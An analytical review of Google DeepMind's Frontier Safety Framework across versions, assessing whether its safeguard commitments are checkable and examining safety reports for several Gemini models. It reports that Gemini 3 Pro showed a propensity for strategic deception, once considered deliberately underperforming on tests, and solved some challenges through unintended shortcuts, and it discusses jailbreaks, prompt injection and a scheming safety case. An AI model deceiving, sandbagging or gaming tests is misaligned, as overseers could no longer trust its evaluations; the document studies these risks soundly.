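A company that kept the old target would be using weak safeguards for a reason that no longer holds. But the limit of one incident hasn't changed, and the company can use it to work out how much stronger its safeguards must become. The company could meet the new target with better filters, identity checks, a smaller release or a method nobody has invented yet.

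Anthropic identified a real difficulty with targets. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, it declined to set a pass mark for red-teaming because the right mark depends on other defences, such as how well the company monitors its model and how quickly it fixes jailbreaks. To see why, suppose attackers find ten universal jailbreaks a year in one company's model, and the company closes each of them in three days. They find only two in a competitor's model, but each one works for 60 days:

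10 × 3 = 30 days

2 × 60 = 120 days

The first company does worse on a test that counts jailbreaks, but if the jailbreaks don't overlap, its model is open to misuse for a quarter as long. The total number of days open to misuse is a better measure of the danger, and a limit on that total would leave each company free to choose between preventing jailbreaks and fixing them faster. The difficulty is therefore a reason to set the target for the defences as a whole.

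Deciding which outcome to measure is harder. The worst attacks are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that the safeguards work, and a company may never learn that someone used its model to plan one. It would have to measure something else, such as the number of days a jailbreak worked or how much dangerous help skilled testers could get in a fixed time. There is also no agreed figure to aim for. METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus or clear framework for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Google could fairly say that any number it chose would be partly arbitrary, and a company could choose one that is easy to meet.

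Even an imperfect number chosen before the tests limits what the company can decide afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 requirement to specify its evidence in advance was a step in this direction, because the company could choose the evidence but had to do so before seeing the results. The requirement did not guarantee a public number. In the table that matches its measures to the standard, Anthropic listed offline monitoring, rewards for reported jailbreaks and threat intelligence for this requirement, but no number.

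Google's security rules already state a goal and leave the measures open, so the company evidently doesn't think it should leave a goal unstated just because methods change. It could set a similar goal for deployment, for example that a team of trained biologists with a month of access should not be able to get reliable help with the hardest steps in making a weapon.

Google may already have much of what it needs to do this. In version 3.1, it says it combines test results with "expert-driven estimates of other parameters" to assess the remaining risk and to notice changes that would invalidate the assessment. It would still need to set a limit in advance. Google has published reasons for applying one process to every CCL and for leaving the measures open, but not for dropping the limit on incidents.

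## Whether the 2024 levels were ever checkable

People who think little was lost argue that the 2024 levels looked more binding than they were. Google's two tables listed hardened workstations and robustness targets, but Google never said which models would get them, so readers couldn't tell what it would do when a model became dangerous. Two reviewers made much the same complaint within five weeks of version 1.0, long before anyone knew Google would drop the levels.

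### The first reviews

Stein-Perlman published *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* the day after Google released the framework. He mainly objected that Google had not connected its safeguards to test results or any other trigger, so it had promised nothing in advance about what it would do. He noted that Google often used the word "aim" but never "commit". Google was only "aiming" to follow even its testing schedule, which had exact figures.

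Stein-Perlman also thought the text was too imprecise for anyone to commit to. If Google's chief executive had pledged to follow version 1.0 to the letter, Google would have had to test its models regularly, which he agreed was definite enough to promise. But it would not have had to apply any particular safeguard, because no test result required one.

The same gap made it hard to judge the critical capability levels (CCLs). Most seemed high to him, but he said nobody could call them too high without knowing which safeguards went with them. A high threshold might be fine if strong safeguards start well before a model reaches it, but reckless if they start only then.

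Stein-Perlman wanted companies to make hard commitments and also to say what they expected to do, with a clear line between the two. He found the testing plans reasonable, had heard that DeepMind's safety team had more detailed ones, and wondered whether Google had rushed to publish the document before the Seoul summit. But he was unhappy that Google had not promised to publish its test results, or even to announce when a model crossed a threshold.

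A DeepMind employee replied that the company preferred to try the framework out and fix its problems first, since the science was young. They were also glad that Google's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones they were willing to make. So the omission was probably deliberate, since a company that expects to be held to its commitments has a reason not to make them too early.

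Shah and colleagues conceded that summer that the framework contained no commitments, but wrote that they ultimately cared about "whether the work is actually done". They pointed to the dangerous capability tests they had run and reported for Gemini 1.5, which they considered enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about Gemini 1.5, but it doesn't explain what Google would do with a model whose tests did not rule out extreme risk.

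Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave Google more credit in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). He thought any framework, even a highly incomplete one, was far better than none, because outsiders can criticise and improve a plan only once they have seen it. He liked that Google's rules covered the whole company, whereas OpenAI shared its models with Microsoft, which OpenAI's rules did not bind. He also welcomed the framework's treatment of AI research as a separate category and its plan to test again after periods of fine-tuning.

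Mowshowitz criticized some details. Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, while Anthropic had chosen fourfold and OpenAI twofold. Google had also left out persuasion, although DeepMind had already tested Gemini 1.5 for it. (Google added a CCL for harmful manipulation fifteen months later, in version 3.0.) But when Mowshowitz went through the CCLs, he could not tell what DeepMind would do about each one: "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans." He concluded, as Stein-Perlman had, that the document was weak and unambitious.

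The two reviewers read the hold clause differently. Mowshowitz took it as a promise to halt development and deployment if a model reached a CCL before its safeguards were ready, while Stein-Perlman found no commitments anywhere in the document. The clause falls between these readings, since Google said it would either stop or add protocols such as more precise tests.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) warns that if commitments are imprecise, two people can interpret a developer's promises differently. It also sets the demanding standard that a third party should be able to implement the framework from its description. Another laboratory trying to implement version 1.0 could have bought the workstations, but it would not have known when to start using them.

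### Firm verbs and definite promises

Counting verbs is a rough way to judge a text like this. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said that it "will" formulate a response plan when a model passes the early warning tests, and that it will apply "appropriate mitigations", but it did not specify what the plan would contain. The testing schedule gave exact figures but used a weaker verb.

Whether version 1.0 contained commitments also depends on the definition. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, defines them broadly, counting any sentence in which the company is the subject and the verb is something like "will", "aim", "expect" or even "may". By that definition, version 1.0 contained many commitments. But the study has a separate category for actions that a particular test result obliges a company to take, and version 1.0 contained few of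 these beyond the response plan and the hold clause.

Stein-Perlman's point about triggers is therefore stronger than his point about vocabulary. The word "commit" does not appear in versions 2.0, 3.0 or 3.1 either, so its absence doesn't show whether Google's promises became more or less definite.

### The five parts in each version

An outsider can check a commitment if it has a definite trigger, a required measure, visible evidence, an identifiable decision-maker and a consequence. The two tables below apply these five criteria to the wording of each version. "Yes" means that an outsider could apply the wording without asking Google what it meant, and "partly" means that Google specified something but left an important part to its own judgement. The ratings cover only what Google promised in the framework, since it can publish more than it promised.

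For security, the wording compares as follows.

| Part | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No: no CCL calls for a particular level | Partly: each misuse CCL has a level, and some have figures | Partly: misuse and AI research CCLs have levels, but no figures | Partly: as in 3.0, and the TCLs have no level |
| Required measure | Yes: named measures, such as tamper-resistant workstations | Partly: RAND's goals without RAND's measures | Partly: goals and optional examples, or whatever Google finds adequate | Partly: fuller examples at level 2+, with the same alternative |
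| Evidence | No: Google promised to publish nothing about security | No: it aimed to inform governments, and only of unmitigated risks | No: same aim as in 2.0 | No: same aim as in 2.0 |
| Decision-maker | No: Google named nobody | Partly: it named three councils as examples of who approves response plans | No: "we" assess whether security is adequate | No: "we" still make the assessment |
| Consequence | Partly: a hold, or extra steps such as more tests | No: a hold was only a possibility | No: Google implied a stop without stating one | No: same as in 3.0 |

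The deployment rules have a different pattern.

| Part | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No: no CCL calls for a particular level | Partly: any misuse CCL, some with figures | Partly: any misuse or AI research CCL, without figures | Partly: any TCL or CCL, without figures |
| Required measure | Partly: at level 2, a robustness target that Google would set later | Partly: a safety case, with no standard for "adequate" | Partly: a safety case showing an "acceptable" increase in risk | Partly: a risk assessment, plus a safety case at a CCL, to the same standard |
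| Evidence | No: the target and test results could stay private | No: the safety case could stay private | No: same as in 2.0 | No: the risk assessment could stay private too |
| Decision-maker | No: Google named nobody to set or apply the target | Partly: a "corporate governance body", with councils named for a related decision | Partly: a "governance function" without a name | Partly: same as in 3.0 |
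| Consequence | Yes, at level 2: no release until the safeguards meet the target | Yes: no general release without approval | Yes: no external release without approval | Yes: same as in 3.0 |

Some of these ratings are debatable. No trigger gets a "yes", because Google runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached a CCL. A more generous reader could accept a threshold with a figure in it, such as the tenfold fall in the cost of cyberattacks in version 2.0, as definite enough. Adding up the cells would also be a mistake, because a precise measure is of little use if nothing ever triggers it.

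No version of Google's framework has tied a specific ability to a specific list of required security measures. If version 2.0 had kept the old table and required tamper-resistant workstations for any model that substantially accelerates AI research, outsiders would have had a definite rule, but they still could not have checked whether Google followed it. Level 2+ in version 3.1 comes closest. Google recommends it for three CCLs and gives concrete examples, but says only that the measures "may include" them.

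The strongest part of the deployment rules has always been the consequence. Under the old level 2 and every later version, Google must keep a model off the market until it satisfies a requirement, which used to be meeting a target and is now persuading an internal body.

The evidence row is "no" in every column of both tables. Google has never made a promise about these safeguards that outsiders could verify from what it committed to showing them, so strictly speaking, the people who say nothing checkable was lost are right. Google isn't unusual in this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public.

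However, the strict test does not account for evidence that can turn up later, through a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator's request. A reader of those records could recognise a breach of some rules but not of others.

### An invented case: 14 successes in 1,000 attempts

This example is invented, except for the rules. A model reaches the CCL for cyberattacks. Before testing the safeguards, Google sets a target of at most 10 successful attacks on them in 1,000 attempts. Red-teamers then make 1,000 attempts and succeed 14 times, each time getting help that the model should have refused.

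If Google had assigned deployment level 2 to that CCL in 2024, the model would have failed, and Google would have had to strengthen the safeguards and retest them before release. It could not have justified release by arguing that 14 was close enough or that a competitor's model did worse.

Even so, a numerical target is harder to check than it looks. If each attempt is independent and the safeguards' true failure rate is 1%, a test of this size will still produce 14 or more successful attempts about 13% of the time. If the true rate is 1.4%, the safeguards will still pass about one test in six, and four more tests of the unchanged safeguards would give Google a slightly better than even chance of at least one pass. To be at least 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, Google would need to see no more than four successful attempts. In version 1.0, Google said it had to demonstrate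 that the safeguards met the target, but not how confident it had to be or whether it could repeat a failed test.

Google had not actually assigned level 2 to anything. Under version 1.0 as published, it could have waited for the alarm, drawn up a response plan and chosen level 1, where red-teaming has no pass mark. The 14 successes would then have been useful information, but they could not have counted as a failure to meet the level.

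Under version 3.1, the reviewers in the governance function decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind allows them to take into account, for example, that:

- the safeguards stopped 98.6% of the attempts;
- the release will go only to 50 vetted security companies;
- a competitor's public model at the same CCL lets through 40 attempts in 1,000;
- few people have seriously tried to misuse models with this ability.

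They could reasonably approve the release on those grounds. They could also refuse a model that met the old target, for instance because attempts at misuse had risen sharply. Security is a separate condition. Google recommends level 2+ for the weights of such a model, unless it finds other protection adequate.

Now suppose that Google releases the model without improving it, and someone leaks the target and the test results.

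| Rules in force | Could Google release the model? | What the leak would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment level 2, if Google had assigned it | Not until the safeguards met the target | That Google broke its rule |
| Version 1.0 as published | Yes, if it chose level 1 | Very little, since level 1 had no pass mark |
| Version 3.1 | Yes, if the governance function accepted the risk | Very little, unless the leak also showed that nobody had approved the release |

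Version 3.1 is much harder to check than a safeguard level would have been if Google had assigned one. But it is slightly easier to check than the rules Google actually published in 2024, because it at least requires an approval, and someone could later find that the approval was missing.

### What a scale without a mapping was worth

Defenders of the old levels can fairly reply that even a scale that didn't bind Google let other people specify how much protection they wanted. Mowshowitz used it this way in the same review that called the document weak. He would accept security level 2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro for the time being, with preparations to move up, but he wanted level 4 and no release for a model at one of the first CCLs. Someone who wants stronger deployment safeguards today can say that Google's reviewers should ask for more, but has no published scale for specifying how much more.

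Google also said in 2024 that it would map the CCLs to both sets of levels. It gave no date, and Stein-Perlman suspected that the plans might arrive only after a model had triggered a warning. It was still reasonable to expect a mapping, and outsiders could easily check whether Google had published one.

For security, Google met most of the expectation, and the main shortfall was that it dropped the concrete measures. When Google DeepMind announced the recommended RAND levels in version 2.0, it called the work a "mapping process". The levels were only recommendations, but people could dispute them because Google had published them. Stein-Perlman could complain that they were low, and anyone could see that Google raised the recommendations for weapons and cyberattacks to 2+ in April 2026.

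For deployment, Google gave every misuse CCL the same process, which it derived from level 2. Google could call this a mapping too, but it covers only the procedure, and the strength of the safeguards was the reason for having levels. Dragan and colleagues had written that Google outlined its safeguards so that it could "tailor the strength of the mitigations to each CCL". Under a single process, outsiders know that a review will happen but not how well the safeguards must work to pass it.

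A finished mapping might have told outsiders that cyberattacks called for deployment level 2, but it probably wouldn't have given them the target of 10 in 1,000, which Google had never offered to publish.

Google did say how strong deployment safeguards needed to be for one ability. The 2024 list included a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself, which Mowshowitz had called "a five alarm fire". Google removed that CCL in version 2.0 and moved most of the concern to its new section on deceptive alignment. A footnote said that, for misuse, the ability needed no heightened deployment safeguards and SL2 would be enough for security. Few readers of the 2024 tables would have guessed that, and they could disagree with it once Google had written it down. Google has made no comparable statement about deployment safeguards for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

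## How safeguard decisions were made and reported for Gemini models

Google's safety reports on its own models are the best public evidence of what its internal reviews produce. Google released three of these models under different versions of the framework: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025, version 2.0), Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, version 3.0) and Gemini 4 Argon (autumn 2026, version 3.1). For each, a reader would want to know whether Google published a safety case, which security level it had reached, and what result would have stopped the release.

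### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think explores several answers to a problem at once. Google ran its full set of tests for dangerous capabilities on the model because it found Deep Think much more capable than the Gemini 2.5 Pro models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that Deep Think was the first Gemini model to cross the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical capability level (CCL).

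Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on three external sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Google gives such scores limited weight because making a weapon requires this knowledge but also much more. Specialists then graded the model's longer answers and found some precise enough to be potentially usable, but the model did not consistently get a user past every difficult step.

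Google relied most on the model's general abilities and on an exercise with 15 experts, eight of its own and seven from outside. The experts worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They thought it gave substantial help with some stages of an attack, compared with searching the web. Google did not publish their estimates, and it withheld details of the scenarios to prevent misuse. That reason is fair, but outsiders can't tell from what Google published how much help would be cause for alarm.

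Google released the model with usage limits and measures to block dangerous answers. Software also reviewed usage afterward and flagged possible misuse for human reviewers. These reviewers, who included weapons specialists, could have accounts closed. Google argued that making such a weapon takes many exchanges with the model, so the safeguards have many chances to detect an attempt.

With invented numbers, suppose an attacker needs 50 dangerous answers and the monitor notices only 5% of such exchanges. If each exchange is an independent chance of detection, the attacker's chance of escaping notice is:

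0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

Even a weak monitor would catch this attacker about 92% of the time. But if the attacker finds a way of asking that the monitor always misses, the number of exchanges makes no difference. Google's red teams tested for universal jailbreaks, but Google did not say in the card how often they succeeded.

Version 2.0 called for a safety case once a model had reached a CCL. Google chose to write one for Deep Think while still unsure whether the model had reached a CCL, which was more cautious than the text required. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. The model card names the council as the body that made release decisions.

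The public doesn't know what the council read, because Google mentioned the safety case but did not publish it. Outside testers had delivered only interim results when the model card came out, so Google made its decision without their final conclusions.

Google was more definite about security. It wrote that its protections had "already been aligned with RAND SL2" and called SL2 the level "required" for this CCL, although the framework only recommends it. The word "already" supports the suspicion that Google had to do little extra to meet SL2. Google did not list the measures behind the claim, so readers can't check it.

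### A harder hacking test for Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model had reached no CCL and had come closest on cyberattacks.

| Area | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Alert threshold reached; CCL not ruled out | Alert threshold not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached; 4 of 12 hard challenges solved | Alert threshold reached; 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, and 0 of 13 new ones |
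| AI research | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No CCL at the time | Below the alert threshold |
| Stealth and situational awareness | 1 of 4 and 3 of 11 challenges solved | 1 of 4 and 3 of 11 challenges solved |

The 12 older challenges each cover one step of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, which put it clearly over the alert threshold, although its score is not strictly comparable with those of earlier models because it had better tools and longer runs. Google then used 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks, in which a model has to break in, map the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that it was below the CCL.

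Google scored the older challenges generously. It gave the model 75 attempts at each one and counted a single success as a solution. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries would solve such a challenge more than half the time:

1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 0.53

Google also counted two challenges that the model had solved through unintended shortcuts, after experts concluded that it could probably have solved them properly. The score of 11 may therefore overstate how reliably the model would work for an attacker, though an early warning test should err toward overstatement.

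If the 13 new challenges are a fair sample of such attacks, a score of zero is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a model that could complete about one in five of them. Google called these results preliminary.

Google says it foresaw that its model would exhaust the old test, and that it built the new, harder challenges with the same outside company. A suspicious reader could still object that Google introduced them just as the model was about to reach that point. The new challenges are also more realistic, because a model that can perform each step but can't join the steps together is less useful to a criminal. I find nothing wrong with the new test itself.

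Google gave no pass mark for the test, so readers know that 0 out of 13 was low enough, but not whether 3 or 6 would have been too many.

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reproduces a passage in which Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and had also reached the alert threshold, but still fell short of the CCL.

### The weapons alert that went away

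Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology tasks and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Yet Google placed it below the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which Deep Think had crossed three months earlier.

Google rewrote the CCL between August and November. Under the August definition, a model reached the CCL if it could significantly help someone with few resources to follow scientific protocols, and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Under the November definition, a model reached it if its help would add to expected harm on a severe scale in a set of reference scenarios. Google considered the new definition better matched to real harm. It also reported that further analysis had shown that Deep Think was below the CCL after all.

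Google DeepMind also had new evidence about Gemini 3 Pro. Experts who tried to get help with an attack found that the model mostly saved time compared with using the web. Outside testers found that on chemical and biological risks it gave little help to people without much technical training, and sometimes hindered them. Other outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

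Google also drew on early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work with either AI models or the internet alone. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. Google gave no figures from the trial in its report.

This may well have been a sound correction. Watching novices work in a laboratory gives better evidence of danger than a multiple-choice test, and a company should be able to withdraw a false alarm. But the definition, the evidence and the model all changed at once, and Google reported its new conclusion about Deep Think without the supporting analysis. Readers can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the alarm under the August definition.

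### How Google approved Gemini 3 Pro

Under version 3.0, a model below every CCL counts as an acceptable risk, so Google did not have to make a safety case for Gemini 3 Pro. It kept safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse anyway, as a precaution. They were meant to block answers that would give concrete help with an attack and to allow anything abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. Google judged that its cyber safeguards "substantially reduce the risk", but gave no measurement of the reduction.

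| What a reader could learn | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Mentioned, not published | None mentioned, and none due |
| Security level | "Aligned with" SL2 | Types of measure listed, but no level |
| Who approved the release | The Responsibility and Safety Council | "Google's internal decision making processes" |
| Result that would have stopped it | Not stated | Not stated |

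The Gemini 3 Pro report contains far more about tests than the Deep Think card does, but less about the safeguard decision, partly because Google had found the model below every CCL and so had less to decide. The decision therefore depended mostly on that finding, which experts reached by judging the test results.

External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but concluded that it was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was too poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation. The argument is reasonable, and readers can follow it because Google published both the finding and its reply. But Google had set no criteria for acceptable risk in this area, so its experts relied on judgement.

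The argument also depends on the model having performed as well as it could in the tests. Google found transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment, and in one it considered deliberately underperforming but decided against it. Google looked for cases in which the model had deliberately underperformed and found none.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of system cards and similar documents that includes this report, argues that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where there is a gap in that reasoning, it argues, readers get a summary of "institutional judgement" that they can only partly trace. For the cyber result, the gap is between the score of 0 out of 13 and the conclusion that the model was below the CCL, because Google did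 not explain what score would have supported the opposite conclusion.

### Gemini 4 Argon goes to defenders first

Google took a different approach with Argon. On 30 September 2026, it began giving the model to a select group of trusted cyber defenders, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. They got it through the Fairwind Program, which Kitson (2026) describes in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* as a limited-access initiative by Google DeepMind and Google Cloud.

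According to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026), these users received Argon without its cyber guardrails. Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. The arrangement makes sense because defenders often need the same help as attackers. For example, a security team may have to write code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's software to find out whether the flaw is dangerous, but a filter for the general public should block requests for such code.

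None of the four deployment levels in the 2024 table called for a staged release or for different safeguards for different users. With Fairwind, Google relied on choosing who could use the model. This is good evidence that case-by-case decisions can produce safeguards that a list would have left out.

Under version 2.0, Google could have given a model at a CCL to selected defenders without a review, but version 3.0 required one.

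Selecting users has its own weakness, because an attacker who takes over a partner's account gets the model without its cyber guardrails. Suppose each partner has a one in 1,000 chance of losing control of an account in a year, and that these risks are independent. With 20 partners, the chance of at least one loss is:

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02

With 300 partners, it is:

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

The numbers are invented, but the size of the programme does affect the overall risk. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), Google was adding hundreds of partners to Fairwind by mid-October. If they all get the same access as the first group, the programme needs much stricter checks on each partner to keep that risk from rising.

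### Wider access after two weeks

On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google was opening the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Any developer could now use it through Google's API, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and Google Search.

Google presented stronger safeguards alongside the wider release. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report based on Google's safety post, describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. Google first analyses the request and the conversation around it. Internal components then check for dangerous inputs that appear harmless. Finally, a monitor tracks the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that becomes a problem.

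By comparison, the usage monitoring Google described for Deep Think worked after the fact. Google could add these layers without revising the framework, the kind of flexibility it had argued for.

It is less clear whether the two-week restriction shows that Google is willing to hold a model back. Digital Journal ran a headline about restricting access "over safety concerns", but on the day of the first release, Kavukcuoglu already described Argon as "rolling out soon". *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google had also named paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan as next to get access, though it gave no date for a general launch.

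So Google may have held Argon back until its safeguards were good enough, or it may have planned a two-stage launch and kept to the plan. Both would look the same from outside. Outsiders could tell them apart if Google had announced a condition on 30 September, such as a jailbreak test that Argon's safeguards had to pass before the public got access. If the safeguards failed the test and Google waited, outsiders would see the condition working.

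Google also had commercial reasons to move quickly. A Reuters report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the release as an attempt to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Waiting two weeks before a launch that Google had already announced is some evidence of caution, but much weaker evidence that its reviewers would refuse a release outright.

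### Tests of Argon's safeguards

Google published much more about testing Argon's safeguards than it had for the earlier models. The Gemini 3 Pro report covered the subject in a few sentences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has a chapter of about eight pages on safeguards against misuse.

That chapter divides the tests into two kinds. Coverage tests measure how well the safeguards catch dangerous requests, and Google ran them for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Robustness tests measure how well the safeguards resist attempts to get around them, and Google ran those for cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm. A model could do well on coverage and badly on robustness if its filter catches plain requests for a nerve agent but misses disguised versions of them.

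Google assessed the severity of jailbreaks as well as resistance to them. The report also has sections on independent outside testing for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Punto Informatico reports that, in Google's internal tests, Argon refused dangerous requests such as writing exploit code or making biological weapons, and that Google blocked more CBRN prompts than with earlier models. Such an improvement is welcome, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are sufficient. A hypothetical company that went from blocking 80% of dangerous prompts to blocking 90% would halve the share that get through. Whether the remaining 10% is acceptable would depend on what those prompts ask for and how many people send them.

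The only test figure Punto Informatico reports is for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the model reads. Argon followed such instructions in 0.7% of cases. This result measures protection of users from attackers, so it can't be used to judge how well Google stops users who are attackers themselves.

The restricted launch alone does not show that Argon had reached a CCL, or that Google could not rule one out. This affects how much credit Google's judgement deserves. If Argon had reached the cyber CCL, the framework required a safety case and internal approval before even the Fairwind release, and recommended level 2+ for the weights. If Argon was below every threshold, Google could have released it to everyone on 30 September without breaking its rules, so the wait was voluntary. Punto Informatico does not report whether Argon reached the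 CBRN or cyber CCL.

To assess the Argon decision by the same criteria as the earlier decisions in the table above, a reader would need that verdict, the argument for accepting the remaining risk, the security level protecting the weights, and any pass mark Google set before testing.

### Caution without a stated limit

Google's defenders can point to three models. Google wrote a safety case for Deep Think before it knew whether it needed one. It kept weapons safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro after concluding that the model was below the alert threshold, and it offered Argon first to a small group of vetted users. A company that wanted to do only the minimum would probably have done less in at least the first two cases.

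Critics can accept all of this and still say that nobody outside Google could have predicted its extra caution. Google was free to decide against these precautions, and it could drop them for its next model without breaking a promise. The Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro reports don't give outsiders any result that would have obliged Google to wait.

The critics have the stronger argument about whether readers can check Google's decisions, but these reports also show that Google could answer them with little extra disclosure. In November 2025, Google could have stated how many of its 13 new hacking challenges a model would have to complete for Google to treat the cyber CCL as reached. Readers could then have compared that number with Gemini 3.1 Pro's results three months later.

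## Who can check Google's safeguard decisions

A case-by-case decision can be as easy to check as a list of safeguards if someone independent of Google can examine the evidence and say that the decision was wrong. Google's reviewers see the most evidence, but they aren't independent. Outside experts have mostly had to rely on what Google publishes. Regulators in Europe and California can now demand some of the unpublished evidence.

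### Google's internal bodies

Google named three councils in version 2.0, removed the names in version 3.0, and did not restore them in the short governance section it added in version 3.1. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes that section as "thin" and points out that Google now writes "Google" where it used to write "Google DeepMind". That may only mean the rules cover the whole company, which would be an improvement, but readers can no longer assume that the people who accept the remaining risk work at Google DeepMind.

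An outsider would need to know who appoints Google's reviewers, what test results they see and whether an executive who wants the launch can overrule them to judge how independent they are. Outsiders still wouldn't know these things if Google named the reviewing council, but Google named the council that approved Deep Think, so it can evidently do this without revealing anything dangerous.

### The move of 90 risk assessors

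In late August 2026, Google was preparing to move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of Google DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the team would join Google's global affairs organisation in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation. The move would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work.

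Google announced in an internal email seen by the Wall Street Journal that it was moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter that summarised the Journal's story. The team tests Google's models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

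Some staff were already worried about the laboratory's place in the company. Earlier in August, three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind was losing some of its independence because Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive and nobody would replace him. One called it a small step in a continuing trend.

Moving risk assessors away from the people who build the models could make them more independent. Auditors, for example, usually shouldn't report to the managers whose accounts they check. But a policy unit has its own interest in the results. If the assessors found that a new model gives real help with a nerve agent while their colleagues were telling legislators that Google's safeguards are sufficient, the head of the unit would have a reason to prefer a milder report. There is no evidence that this has happened.

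The assessors also need access to the developers. An assessor who works beside them may hear in March that a model will be able to order laboratory supplies, and can design a test for it, while one in another part of the company may not hear until June, a week before launch. Google used to make this argument itself. *Building for our AI future*, its announcement of an April 2024 reorganisation, said it was moving Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The team it moved out may not be made up of the same people, but the same reasoning applies to it.

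The reports do not establish whether this team has any say in approving safety cases, so the effect on release decisions is uncertain. Google could make the move without changing its framework, because version 3.1 does not specify where risk assessors work or to whom they report. If Google had promised that risk assessors would report to a committee outside its product and policy units, it would have had to publicly amend that promise or break it.

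### An outside review of a published safety case

Google has published at least one full safety case, in which it argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested that argument from outside Google in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. One of them works at SaferAI, which had already scored Google's framework, so the review was not wholly separate from earlier criticism of the company.

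The safety case rests on two premises. The first is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way, so the reviewers had to ask whether each one was true.

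The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that divides a safety case into claims, the arguments that connect them and the supporting evidence. Reviewers look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a step, and accept the conclusion only if no credible doubt remains that could change it. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Each read the safety case alone before the group discussed it, to avoid adopting one another's views. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause harm and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails.

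#### The doubts about the argument

The reviewers objected mainly to the premise about stealth. Google had argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally good at hiding to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused severe harm without hiding anything, because the ordinary checks failed.

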